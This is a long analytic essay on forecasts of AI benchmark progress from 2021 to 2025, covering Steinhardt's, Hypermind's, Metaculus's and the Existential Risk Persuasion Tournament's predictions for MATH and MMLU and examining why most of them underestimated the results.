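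Steinhardt had also doubted the crowd's MATH forecasts. In an August 2021 blog post, he wrote that he had expected MATH to be hard for AI in the near future, and that the prediction of more than 50% by 2025 was "a big update for me". He noted that the crowd's trend was consistent with 80% by about 2028, which seemed "wild" to him, and he wanted to know how the forecasters were reasoning. A year later he acknowledged that he had thought their MATH forecasts aggressive when they had not been aggressive enough. Lifland had criticized him in 2021 for deferring to the crowd too much, but on MATH he would have done better to defer more.

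Steinhardt argued that the typical machine learning researcher would have done worse than the crowd. He based this on his colleagues expecting somewhat slower progress than he did (some of his students expected much faster progress), and on at least one person having told his group that MATH was pointless because it was far beyond what AI could do. This is plausible but anecdotal. Steinhardt had not registered a numerical forecast for 2022, and Planned Obsolescence looked for advance predictions by other researchers and found no similar forecasts.

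In a later online discussion, he put some of the blame on the Hypermind forecasters, saying that, looking back, they "seemed not super good at AI questions" or else hadn't tried hard enough. But forecasters he had chosen for their knowledge of AI were surprised too, so more skill or effort of the kind available in 2021 probably would not have closed more than a small part of the gap on MATH.

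## Later rounds of the Hypermind contest, 2022–2025

Hypermind accepted new forecasts for June 2023 until August 14, 2022, six weeks after Minerva raised the MATH record to 50.3%. Metaculus users were also forecasting results for June 2023 that summer, on questions that copied Hypermind's resolution rules. On July 17, Steinhardt, who wanted machine learning researchers to make their predictions public, published his own forecasts for the same date and his reasoning.

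### Three forecasts of the June 2023 scores

On June 30, 2023, the record scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. The table compares these with the median forecasts from the previous summer. A positive error again means AI did better than forecast.

| Test | Forecaster | Median | Error in points | Where the result fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Steinhardt | 73% | −3.4 | 41st percentile |
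| MATH | Metaculus crowd | 74% | −4.4 | Below the median |
| MATH | Hypermind crowd | 64.1% | +5.5 | Above the median, inside the crowd's range |
| MMLU | Steinhardt | 82% | +4.4 | 66th percentile |
| MMLU | Metaculus crowd | 83% | +3.4 | Slightly above the median |
| MMLU | Hypermind crowd | 72.5% | +13.9 | Far outside the crowd's range |

Hypermind's forecasters missed MMLU by more than they had the year before, when their error was 10.4 points. Of the three sets of forecasts, theirs drew on the most information, because Steinhardt's had been public for four weeks before Hypermind's closed. On MATH, they did better than their median suggests. Steinhardt judged their forecast the best of the three because its distribution was the narrowest and still contained the result.

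In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt ranked Metaculus about level with himself and Hypermind last, with the AI experts and superforecasters from a separate tournament in between. He and Metaculus both had an average error of 3.9 points over two questions, so it is hard to say which forecast better. He reviewed only MATH and MMLU that year, leaving out the video and robustness forecasts. Robustness was the one test on which the crowd had been too optimistic in 2022.

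In the discussion below Steinhardt's review, one Hypermind participant suggested that the contest's traders were less informed about AI. He also recalled that the site plotted current scores next to the forecasts, which may have pulled uninformed forecasts down. Another reader asked whether the crowd figure included old forecasts that nobody had updated. Old forecasts can't have been the main problem on MATH, because the crowd's median for 2023 had risen from 21% to 64.1% in a year.

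### Adding up the possible improvements

Steinhardt produced his forecast in a one-hour meeting with his research group. They asked why Minerva had done so well on MATH and what another lab could improve within a year, and he gave each possible improvement a size in percentage points:

- **Choosing better among a model's answers:** 8 points was easy to imagine, and 25 was possible. The middle-sized Minerva scored 43.4% by majority vote, but on at least 68% of problems one or more of its 256 attempts reached the right answer by sound reasoning.
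- **More training on mathematics:** about 5 points. Google had trained the largest Minerva on 26 billion tokens of technical text, less than one pass through the collection.
- **Better chain-of-thought prompting:** 3 to 5 points, possibly 10.
- **A better-trained model:** about 4 points. Chinchilla had shown that a model trained on more text could match a PaLM-style model four times its size. Making Minerva 8.7 times bigger had added about 7 points, so if every doubling adds the same amount, a fourfold increase is worth 7 × ln 4 / ln 8.7, or about 4.5.
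- **A larger model:** a couple of points, if anyone paid for one.

With 4 points for prompting and 2 for size, the list adds up to 23 points, but Steinhardt did not expect every item to happen. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, he found a gain of more than 14 points easy to imagine, more than 21 fairly plausible, and more than 28 not out of the question. He used these as his 25th, 50th and 80th percentiles, assuming some large organization tried to improve on Minerva. Added to 50.3%, these gains give scores of about 64%, 71% and 78%.

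He then extrapolated the historical trend. The record had risen from 6.9% to 50.3% in under 16 months, or 2.9 points a month by his calculation, and another year at that pace would bring it to 85.1%. But on other benchmarks, slower gains had usually followed a first big jump, so he assumed 60% of the old pace and got 71% again. The agreement between his two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 60% was a guess.

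Steinhardt also considered the chance that nobody would improve the record much. He counted six language models since the start of 2019 that set broad new records, or about 1.7 a year. If such releases arrive at random at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the chance of a year without one is e^−1.7, or 18%. For papers aimed at mathematics he assumed 1.1 a year, which gives a 33% chance of none. Multiplying the two gives 6%, but he settled on 12% because the two are probably correlated and a new language model's developers might not test it seriously on MATH.

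He weighed all this, corrected for his past underestimates of progress, and arrived at a median of 71%. He raised it to 73% after seeing the Metaculus crowd's forecast of 74%.

### Where the 69.6% came from

The new MATH record came from an OpenAI experiment meant to find the best way to train a reward model, a second model that grades solutions so that a system can pick the most promising one. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 extra training on mathematics, had it write 1,860 solutions to each problem and compared ways of choosing among them. A reward model trained on human judgments of every step in a solution picked a correct answer 78.2% of the time. Majority voting, a baseline, got 69.6%.

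The contest had to use the baseline because the better reward model was trained on human-labeled solutions to 4,500 of the 5,000 MATH test problems, and the rules prohibited training on the test set. If the 78.2% had counted, it would have been at roughly the 64th percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, making his forecast look slightly low instead of slightly high.

The score of about 70% also had a 95% margin of error of about 4 points, because the overlap left OpenAI with only 500 problems to test on. Steinhardt's median was 3.4 points too high, so his error could be entirely due to which problems were in the sample.

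The Metaculus crowd's forecast got worse as the date approached. In Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset*, the last median for 2023 was 76.3%, with half the probability between 70.7% and 79.5%. The result fell below that range, in the bottom quarter of the distribution. Some forecasters may have expected the 78.2% score to count.

### What Steinhardt got right and what he forgot

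A year later Steinhardt went back to his list and estimated how much each source had contributed.

| Source of improvement | Estimate in July 2022, in points | Estimated contribution, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing better among answers | 8, up to 25 | 0 |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | −1 |
| Better chain of thought | 3–5, up to 10 | 8 |
| Better-trained model | 4 | 4 |
| Larger model | About 2 | 5 |
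| More general training data | Not on the list | 2 |
| Total | 14 easy to imagine, 21 plausible | 18 |

The actual gain was 19.3 points, so about one point is missing from his total.

He had forgotten that developers usually train larger models on more text. He estimated the effect of size by comparing PaLM-based models trained on the same general data, so his estimate left out the gain from extra text. It was probably also low because the largest Minerva model got less technical training than the middle one. According to Lewkowycz and colleagues, the largest was trained on 26 billion technical tokens and the middle one on 109 billion, so the 7-point gap between them understates the effect of size with equal training.

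Steinhardt had also assumed that every change would be an improvement. OpenAI's mathematics collection held only about 1.5 billion tokens, far less than Google had used, so the new record-holder may have been worse in that respect. He put the loss at only 1 point, because OpenAI's data may have been better filtered and GPT-4 might have seen a lot of mathematics in its original training.

The least certain figure is the 8 points for chain of thought. Before the experiment, Lightman and colleagues had trained GPT-4 briefly on correct solutions to MATH's training problems so that it would put each step on its own line. They said this was meant to teach a format, not new skills. Steinhardt suspected it had also improved the answers, because a similar method had raised another model's score on grade-school word problems from 74% to 82%. He appears to have applied that 8-point gain to a harder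 test and a different model. His breakdown also omits the increase in votes per problem from 64 to 1,860. Since OpenAI had not published GPT-4's size, the entries for size and training are guesses too.

If his breakdown is roughly right, the individual estimates were much less accurate than the total. Compared with the 23-point version of the list, their errors add up to 23 points, but some estimates were too high and others too low, so the totals differ by only 5. Steinhardt called his reasoning "good but not great". He also noted that the most valuable item on his list, a better way of choosing among answers, had worked, adding about 10 points by his estimate, and did not count only because it was ineligible.

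### Why 72.5% on MMLU was too low

Steinhardt had warned in July 2022 that Hypermind's MMLU median looked too low, and he based the warning on results that were already public. Chinchilla held the overall record at 67.5%, but it scored only 54.9% on the science and mathematics subjects. Minerva scored 75.0% on those, using majority voting. They make up 19 of the 57 subjects, so a system as good as Minerva on them and as good as Chinchilla on everything else would gain

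(75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57 = 6.7 points

and score 74.2% overall. Hypermind's forecasters were giving about even odds that a full year of further research would not get as far as 72.5%.

Nobody had built the combined system, and it would have taken some work, since Minerva belonged to Google and Chinchilla to DeepMind. Steinhardt thought there was about a 65% chance that someone would train a model with both strengths. Anyone who agreed had to put their median at 74.2% or higher, before allowing for other progress. The 74.2% figure depends on majority voting. Without it, Minerva scored 63.9% on the science subjects, and the same calculation gives 70.5% overall.

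In his own forecast, he treated 74.2% as the current level. The record had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and he assumed 75% of that pace for the next year, or 10.8 points, which gives 85%. His estimate from a list of likely improvements was only about 79%. He leaned toward 83%, then settled on 82% because of the 18% chance that no new leading model would appear. If he had started from the actual record of 67.5%, the same slowed trend would have given only 78.3%.

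Other researchers' results soon supported the warning. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the previous best score as 75.2%, from Google's Flan-PaLM. That result appeared in October 2022, about two months after Hypermind's forecasts closed, and was already above the crowd's median. GPT-4 then scored 86.4% after seeing five example questions, with no special prompting to reason in steps. The record had risen 18.9 points in just under 12 months, all of it after Steinhardt's forecast. Continuing the old trend from 67.5% would have added only 14.4 points in a year. His assumption of a slowdown was therefore wrong, though counting the untried combination as done offset part of the error.

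The Hypermind participant who criticized the platform's traders said he had stayed out of the MMLU question because he learned GPT-4's result many months before the public did. For part of that year, public forecasters were estimating a score that OpenAI had already measured.

### The 2024 and 2025 rounds

Steinhardt ended his 2023 review by looking forward to the next year's results, but neither he nor Hypermind appears to have published an evaluation for June 2024 or June 2025. The parallel Metaculus questions also went unresolved for long periods. In November 2025, Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022) was still unresolved, although its resolution had been due on June 30.

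Public scores with known dates can stand in for MATH. For June 2024, Inspire2Rise's *Google Gemini Pro 91 percent accuracy math benchmark*, a report on a technology site, reports that a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro with special training in mathematics scored 80.6% with one attempt per problem and about 91% at its best. The higher score fits the Metaculus crowd's median for June 2024, which stood at 91.1% that December. For June 2025, the best score was at least 94.8%, the result of Barnett's question on the best score before 2025.

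| Score as of June 30 | Hypermind forecast, 2021 | Public record | Error in points | Error in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | +1.9 |
| 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | +48.6 | +2.2 |
| 2024 | 31% | About 91% | About +60 | +3.1 |
| 2025 | 52% | At least 94.8% | At least +42.8 | At least +2.8 |

In 2021 Steinhardt described the crowd's range for 2025 as roughly 40% to 60%, though the platform's limits may have narrowed it. The record passed the top of that range two years early.

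About two-thirds of the 2025 error in log odds had already appeared by June 2022. The crowd's forecasts implied a rise of 2.0 in log odds over the next three years, and the record score rose by at least 2.9. The 2021 forecasters also underestimated this later pace, but by much less than they had underestimated the first jump.

Forecasts made after Minerva were far closer to the actual scores. In July 2022 the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for MATH in June 2024 was 83%. By August 2023 it had risen to 88.9%, about two points below the likely result. The crowd's 2022 median for June 2025 was 88%, at least 6.8 points too low. These errors were all underestimates, as the earlier ones were.

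On MMLU, the direction of the error depends on whether answers chosen by majority voting counted. The Decoder's *Gemini 1.5 Pro is now the most capable LLM on the market* gives 91.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro with majority voting and 85.9% without it. The MATH questions allowed majority voting in both 2022 and 2023. If the MMLU question did too, the record in June 2024 was at least 91.7%, and the crowd's 2022 median of 88% was too low. If only the standard method counted, Gemini had not beaten GPT-4's 86.4%, and the same forecast may have been too high. The crowd's median for June 2025 was 93%, only slightly above 91.7%, so a small later gain would determine whether that forecast was too low or too high.

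By then, scores on both tests had little room to rise. The version of Gemini 1.5 Pro without special training in mathematics solved 41% of MATH's hardest problems in May 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Gemini 1.5 Pro (May 2024)*. Two years later, the best score listed there for those problems was 98%.

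## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 2022–2025

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022, while Hypermind's forecasters were predicting MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. XPT participants forecast scores on the same tests, but with a longer lead time. The Forecasting Research Institute organized the tournament. Its co-founder Philip Tetlock is the psychologist whose earlier tournaments produced the first superforecasters. Most of the questions concerned nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and the dangers of AI, and only a few covered AI benchmarks. Superforecasters and domain experts answered those few at the same time and under the same rules, so the two groups can be compared directly.

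### Participants, stages and prizes

Published accounts disagree about how many of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and how many were experts. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* and Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* give 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Williams, in another post written with the institute, gives 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Williams is almost certainly right, because the tournament's report lists 32 experts in AI, 15 in long-run risks generally, 12 in biological risks, 12 in nuclear weapons and 9 in climate, a total of 80.

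The institute recruited the experts through research labs, university departments, blogs, Twitter and organizations that work on existential risk, so they were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% had been to a meetup of effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major danger, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Dropout was also higher among experts (51%) than among superforecasters (19%), so the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in the subject. Participants also raised doubts about the superforecasters. One said the organizers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and another recalled people giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050.

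Participants first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organizers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups, and later merged each superforecaster group with an expert group for a second debate. Participants could revise their forecasts during these stages, and could do so one last time in a fourth stage before forecasting closed on October 31.

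The organizers awarded prizes for accurate forecasts on questions about 2024 and 2030, and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For outcomes too distant to check, they used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

Sources give the number of questions as either 59 or 172, probably because many questions covered several dates. Peter McCluskey, one of the superforecasters, thought even 59 was too many. He wrote that the organizers asked each person to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions, and that discussion mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks, though the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months.

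Sources also disagree about which dates the benchmark questions covered. In a September 2025 post on X, the Forecasting Research Institute described them as forecasts for June 2025. But Steinhardt, who examined the tournament's data in 2023, reported that they covered 2024 and 2030, which matches the dates for the accuracy prizes. The end of 2024 is therefore more likely, and the institute may have confused the forecast date with the evaluation's mid-2025 cutoff. Forecasting closed about 26 months before the end of 2024, or 32 months before June 2025.

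### The probability each group gave to the results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute published an evaluation that September. Its summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives the probability that each group "assigned" to the results AI systems achieved. These figures make sense only as the probability of a score at least as high as the actual one, because the chance of hitting any exact score is tiny.

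On questions like these, participants gave the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of their forecasts, so that probability has to be interpolated. Suppose a forecaster's 75th percentile is 80%, her 95th is 92%, and the result is 86%. The result is halfway between the two, at about her 85th percentile, so she gave roughly a 15% chance to a score at least that high. The outcome percentile is 100 minus the assigned probability, and the last two columns of the table show it for each group.

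| AI result | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' outcome percentile | Experts' outcome percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 91st | 79th |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 93rd | 75th |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 80th | 57th |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% | 98th | 91st |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | 90th | 75th |

QuALITY is a test of multiple-choice questions about long passages. The Olympiad is an annual contest for high school students, and AI systems first reached the gold-medal standard there in July 2025. AI did better than either group's median forecast in all four cases, and the experts gave each result at least twice the probability that the superforecasters did.

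The Olympiad result exaggerates the size of the error. Participants forecast the year in which AI would win gold, so if AI had not won by mid-2025, the question would have stayed open and been left out of the evaluation. Dillon's sample of Metaculus questions had the same problem.

The other three questions had fixed dates and don't share this flaw. On those, the average probability was 12.2% for superforecasters and 30.0% for experts. If a group's probabilities were well calibrated and the three results independent, an average as low as the superforecasters' would occur about once in 120 tries. One as low as the experts' would occur about once in eight, so the experts' result could easily be bad luck.

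The three results weren't independent, however, because better language models raised scores on all three tests. In the extreme case where a single cause drove all three results, the questions amount to one, and the superforecasters' miss had roughly a 1-in-8 chance of happening. The evidence that superforecasters underestimated AI is therefore between moderate and strong, while the evidence that the experts did is weak.

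QuALITY is the least convincing of the three. The experts gave the result a 43.5% chance, so it was close to their median. On a similar Metaculus question, *What will be the best non-human SAT-style score on the hard subset* (elifland, 2022), the crowd's forecast was too high. Its last forecast for the best score on QuALITY's harder questions by the start of 2025 was 80.6, and the result was 69.7. That forecast came after GPT-4, which may have led people to overestimate scores on a test where they had underestimated them in 2022.

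The MATH figures are also puzzling. According to Steinhardt, the AI experts' final forecast for 2024 had a median of 80% and a 95th percentile of 95%. This implies only about a 5% chance of a score of at least 94.8%, where Barnett's question resolved, but the institute reports 21.4%. The institute may have averaged the probabilities of individual experts, which can produce a much higher figure than the group's median curve. For example, if half the experts gave the result a 2% chance and the other half gave it 40%, the average would be 21%. Or the institute may have counted a lower score as the record. On the experts' median curve, drawn in log odds, 21.4% corresponds to a score of about 89%. If the second explanation is right, the experts underestimated MATH by more than the table suggests.

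### The superforecasters' first MATH forecast

The superforecasters' initial forecasts were much less accurate. In the first stage, their 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score was 55%. Google had announced Minerva's score of 50.3% on June 30, 2022, and the median date of the first-stage forecasts was in July. Taken at face value, the group gave less than a 5% chance that the record would rise by five points in two and a half years, but it rose by 19 points in the next year.

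The most likely explanation is that many forecasters didn't know about Minerva. Someone working from the old record of 6.9% could have thought 55% was a generous upper limit. The organizers had sent out the first stage by June 15, so the earliest forecasters couldn't have known about the result, but later ones could have found it with a search. Steinhardt suggested that some may have run out of time. The AI experts' first forecasts were much higher, though he acknowledged that this may only be because they heard about Minerva before the deadline.

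By the final stage, whose median date was in October, the superforecasters had raised their forecasts sharply but still ended below the experts. In August 2023, with another year of results available, the Metaculus crowd saw a 25% chance that the 2024 MATH score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 50% chance that the MMLU score would. The chances of exceeding the experts' 95th percentiles were 15% for MATH and 30% for MMLU. The experts looked better because their medians were higher, even though they had left a smaller gap between their median and their 95th percentile.

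McCluskey's account helps explain why the superforecasters didn't move further. He wrote that many of them suspected recent AI progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and that he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He had some success with a person who doubted that an AI could ever understand causality, by pointing to existing research on the subject. This is one participant's impression, but it fits the numbers. The superforecasters accepted Minerva's published score, but whether the next two years would bring similar gains was a matter of judgment, and they remained skeptical.

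Their skepticism extended to what companies would spend on AI. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates. The superforecasters expected the most expensive training run to cost $35 million by 2024, and the experts expected $60 million, which was Epoch AI's estimate of current spending. Both groups expected slower growth afterward than Epoch AI did. The superforecasters' range was 6% to 11% a year, the experts' was 6% to 20%, and Epoch AI's was 34% to 91%.

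### Equal overall, unequal on AI

According to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters and experts answering in their own field were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were 0.18 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance between the 50th and 57th percentiles of a bell curve, and the difference was not statistically significant.

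This is compatible with the AI results because the four in the table were a small share of the total, and because the experts lost ground elsewhere. The clearest cases are in climate technology:

| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tons a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

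Both groups were too optimistic, especially the experts. The experts' forecast for carbon capture was 60 times too high, and the superforecasters' was 32 times too high.

The climate experts and the AI experts were mostly different people, but both groups expected faster progress in their own field than the generalists did. This made the AI experts more accurate than the generalists, because AI progressed quickly, and the climate experts less accurate, because green technology progressed slowly. The AI experts' better forecasts may be partly due to a general tendency of specialists to expect fast progress in their own field, which happened to be right for AI after 2022.

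Optimism can't be the whole explanation. The AI experts' first-stage MATH forecasts suggest that they were also better informed, and knowing the current record helps in forecasting a benchmark score. Because there are only two fields to compare and the AI questions are all correlated, the tournament can't show how much of the gap came from knowledge and how much from optimism.

### Losing to simple rules

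The institute also compared the participants with two formulas, one that predicts no change and one that extrapolates past trends. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either formula. Members of the public, mostly college graduates from Britain and the United States, answered some of the same questions and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, at about the 3rd percentile.

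The formulas succeeded largely because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Suppose ten questions each concern an independent event with a true probability of 3%. A perfect forecaster says 3% for each, and a crude rule says 0%. The chance that none of the ten happens is 0.97^10, or 74%, and in that case the crude rule scores better than the perfect forecaster. In the remaining 26% of cases it scores worse, by a much larger margin. Over a couple of years and a few dozen questions, though, often none of the unlikely events happens.

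Other questions concerned quantities that change slowly. Machines captured very little carbon dioxide from the air in both 2022 and 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been much closer than either group's.

The same rule of assuming no change fails badly on a benchmark. A forecast in summer 2022 that the MATH record would stay at 50.3% would have been more than 40 points too low by the end of 2024. The institute's comparison pools all 38 questions, so it doesn't show whether people or trend extrapolation predicted AI scores better.

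Combining forecasts improved accuracy more than expertise did. The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts, or roughly as good as those of someone at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, and it did not beat trend extrapolation.

Taking the median of a group's forecasts cancels out errors only when some forecasts are too high and others too low. If five people forecast scores of 60, 70, 75, 80 and 95 and the result is 76, their average error is 9.2 points, but the median is off by 1. If the result is 90, their average error is 16 points and the median is still off by 15. Most participants' forecasts on the AI questions were too low, so taking the median could not correct much of the error.

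### Short-run accuracy and long-run risk

The organizers had hoped that accuracy on near-term questions would indicate whose views on long-term risks to trust. The experts and superforecasters disagreed widely about those risks. The experts' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the superforecasters' was 0.38%.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views over months of discussion. They suggest that participants may have looked mainly for evidence that confirmed what they already believed, since nobody expected to be proved wrong about the distant future any time soon.

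In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that, in both groups, participants who better predicted others' forecasts gave lower estimates of various risks by 2100. The pattern has not appeared so far for accuracy about real events. When the institute compared participants' scores on the 38 questions with their risk estimates, the correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant.

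The forecasts themselves may explain the lack of correlation. Karger and colleagues found that people who thought AI very dangerous made unusually extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. If worried and unworried forecasters gave similar answers about 2024, the results for that year can't be used to determine which group forecasts better, however accurate the scoring. A comparison based only on AI questions would be more relevant to AI risk, but it would rest on a few results with largely the same cause.

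Questions on which superforecasters and experts disagreed more resolve in 2030. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of advanced AI, will have said by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

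## Why the forecasts of 2021–2023 were too low

Hypermind's crowd, the superforecasters and experts in the XPT, and Steinhardt all underpredicted language-model scores at some point between 2021 and 2023. People who have reviewed these misses have proposed at least seven causes. Nearly all of them seem convincing as explanations of the 2022 MATH result, since any habit that makes forecasters cautious would help explain an error of 37.6 points. The MMLU misses, forecasts from platforms with different rules, and the CIFAR-10 robustness test, on which Hypermind's forecasters were too optimistic, are more useful for distinguishing between the causes.

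### Too little data near zero

An S-shaped curve is almost flat at the bottom, so low scores look much the same whether the steep part is one year away or ten. When the Hypermind contest opened in August 2021, the MATH record consisted of one score, 6.9%, from five months earlier. The three curves in the table all pass through that score and differ only in how fast the log odds rise.

| Rise in log odds per year | Score in June 2022 | Score in June 2025 |
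|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 39% |
| 1 | 22% | 85% |
| 2 | 51% | 99.8% |

The crowd forecast 12.7% and 52% for those dates, close to the slowest curve, but the actual score in 2022 was almost exactly on the fastest.

Scores on MATH rose only slightly with model size, which gave forecasters little to extrapolate from. Hendrycks and colleagues had trained four versions of GPT-2, from 0.1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters, which scored 5.4%, 6.2%, 6.4% and 6.9%. With 5,000 test problems, each score has a standard error of about 0.3 points, so some of the gaps could be noise. A straight line through the first and last scores, plotted against the logarithm of model size, reaches 40% at about 10^35 parameters, the figure the MATH team published. Fitting the line to log odds instead gives about 10^19. Both methods are reasonable, and either would have led a forecaster to rule out 40% for the foreseeable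 future.

Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) tested S-curve forecasts on scores from 36 model sizes, fitting the curves to the smaller models and predicting the scores of the larger ones. Predictions across a tenfold increase in computing were off by an average of 6 points for overall scores on MMLU and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult language tasks. The method could not predict a steep rise far ahead when all the models used for fitting had low scores.

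Scarce data can't explain Hypermind's two MMLU misses, because the record on that test was already well above the guessing level before each one.

An unpredictable curve doesn't explain why forecasters were so confident about MATH. It would have justified a very wide forecast, but the crowd gave a narrow one. One reader of Steinhardt's 2022 results argued that even a score of 80% should have had more than a 5% chance, because so few people had tried the test. He admitted he was arguing with hindsight.

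### Methods that nobody had combined

Minerva depended on written-out reasoning, which had already failed once on MATH. When Hendrycks and colleagues prompted their largest GPT-2 to write a full solution before its answer, accuracy fell from 6.9% to 5.3%. They suspected that one early mistake derailed everything the model wrote after it, and said that solutions might help once models became more reliable. They showed the much larger GPT-3 eight problems with final answers but no working, and limited its replies to 20 tokens. Forecasters in 2021 therefore had no result from a large model with room to work, which would have been more informative.

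The other ingredients were also new or only partly visible to forecasters. Lewkowycz and colleagues credit majority voting to a 2022 paper and written-out reasoning to papers from 2021 and 2022, but forecasting had closed at the end of September 2021. The MATH paper contained one good clue about training data. After training on 23 gigabytes of mathematics exercises, a model with 0.1 billion parameters scored 5.4%, about the same as a GPT-3 model 130 times its size that had not trained on them. But both scores were so low that the finding was easy to overlook.

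The methods also increased each other's gains. Google's training on mathematical text added 12.6 points to the smallest PaLM model's score and 24.8 to the largest's, and voting then added another 11.3 and 16.7 points, respectively. A forecaster who measured each gain on a small model and added them up would still have forecast too low.

This explanation accounts for MATH better than any other, but it explains little about MMLU. Gopher and Chinchilla both beat the crowd's June 2022 forecast by answering after a few examples, as GPT-3 had, without voting or written-out reasoning. Chinchilla did differ in being trained more heavily for its size. In *AI Forecasting Two Years In*, Steinhardt attributes GPT-4's 86.4% mainly to scaling up. He had listed better reasoning prompts and retrieval (looking facts up in a database) as possible sources of progress on MMLU, but GPT-4 used neither to get its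 score.

Forecasts made by listing possible improvements tend to leave some out, because nobody can list a method that doesn't exist yet. Steinhardt's remedy was to reserve some probability for "other" sources of gain. He noted that companies may use training tricks they never report, but also that no one may get around to trying a known improvement on a given test, which would hold the record down.

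### Anchoring and old forecasts

People who estimate by starting from a given number often adjust too little, a bias psychologists call anchoring. The current scores that Hypermind displayed may have anchored its forecasters.

The best evidence for anchoring comes from MMLU in August 2022. The crowd's median forecast for the following June was only 5 points above the record shown on the site, although the record had just risen 7.5 points in under four months. The record then rose 18.9 points. In the same month, though, the same site's crowd forecast that MATH would rise 13.8 points above its record, almost three-quarters of the way to the eventual result. Anchoring also does not fit well with the crowd's original forecast for 2025, which was 45 points above the only score then available. Those forecasters expected a long, steady climb. Nobody appears to have compared forecasts made with and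 without the record displayed, so the size of the effect is unknown.

Old forecasts can lower a crowd's median even if most people have updated. In a rough model, everyone who returned to the site in 2022 held Steinhardt's distribution for MATH, with a median of 73%, and everyone else left a much lower forecast from 2021 in place. If a quarter of the crowd never returned, the pooled median would be the 33rd percentile of Steinhardt's distribution, which is 66%. Hypermind's median was 64.1%, which the model reproduces if about 30% never returned. To reproduce the 72.5% on MMLU, about 40% or more would have to have never returned.

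Those shares are plausible, but Hypermind has not said how many forecasts were old. Old forecasts can't explain why the first year's forecasts were too low, because the contest had been open for less than two months when it closed to forecasts for June 2022.

### The cap on the width of a forecast

Hypermind limited how wide a forecast could be, and the limit varied by question. In his 2021 notes on the MMLU question, written before any result was known, Lifland asked why the limit was so low. He later gave a 40% chance that his 90% interval would have included the result without the limit.

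For a bell curve centered on the crowd's MMLU forecast of 57.1%, the actual 67.5% falls at the 95th percentile if the standard deviation is 6.3 points. A cap on the standard deviation below that would have put the result above the 95th percentile. For MATH, the same calculation requires a standard deviation of 23 points around 12.7%, which puts 29% of the curve below zero. A forecast of "probably about 10%, possibly 50%" needs a lopsided distribution instead of a bell curve. Lifland could have built one on Metaculus by mixing several curves, but not on Hypermind. Even so, he did not use the full width that Hypermind allowed on MATH.

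A cap on the width of a forecast doesn't lower its median and may even raise it, because a forecaster who wants to give more weight to high scores has to shift the whole curve toward them. Lifland described this problem on one of the computing questions, where he wanted a longer upper tail and a lower center. The cap made Hypermind's forecasters look more surprised than they were, at least on MMLU, but it can't have caused the low medians. Samotsvety's MATH forecast, made without a cap, was also far too low.

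### Generalists and experts

Many of Hypermind's forecasters were generalists, and the gap between superforecasters and AI experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's results suggests that this mattered.

But expertise had not helped much a year earlier. When Steinhardt first saw the crowd's forecast of a 52% score on MATH in 2025, he wrote that he was not sure his own range would have reached 50%.

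Surveys suggest that experts outside the contests also underestimated progress. Planned Obsolescence describes two surveys in which Katja Grace of AI Impacts asked machine learning researchers when AI would reach various milestones. The 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated overall, though progress was faster than they expected in language and programming and slower in games and robotics. The mid-2022 respondents expected AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay or answer easily searchable factual questions better than an expert, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 could do both within months. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2023 that he and many others had been surprised.

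Steinhardt attributes the improvement between 2021 and 2022 partly to effort. The expert opinions he had in mind in 2021 came from hallway conversations, but by 2022 experts were writing down numbers, sometimes for money. Those who volunteer to do so may also be better informed than their colleagues, so comparing the two years doesn't separate gains in knowledge from the effects of effort and self-selection.

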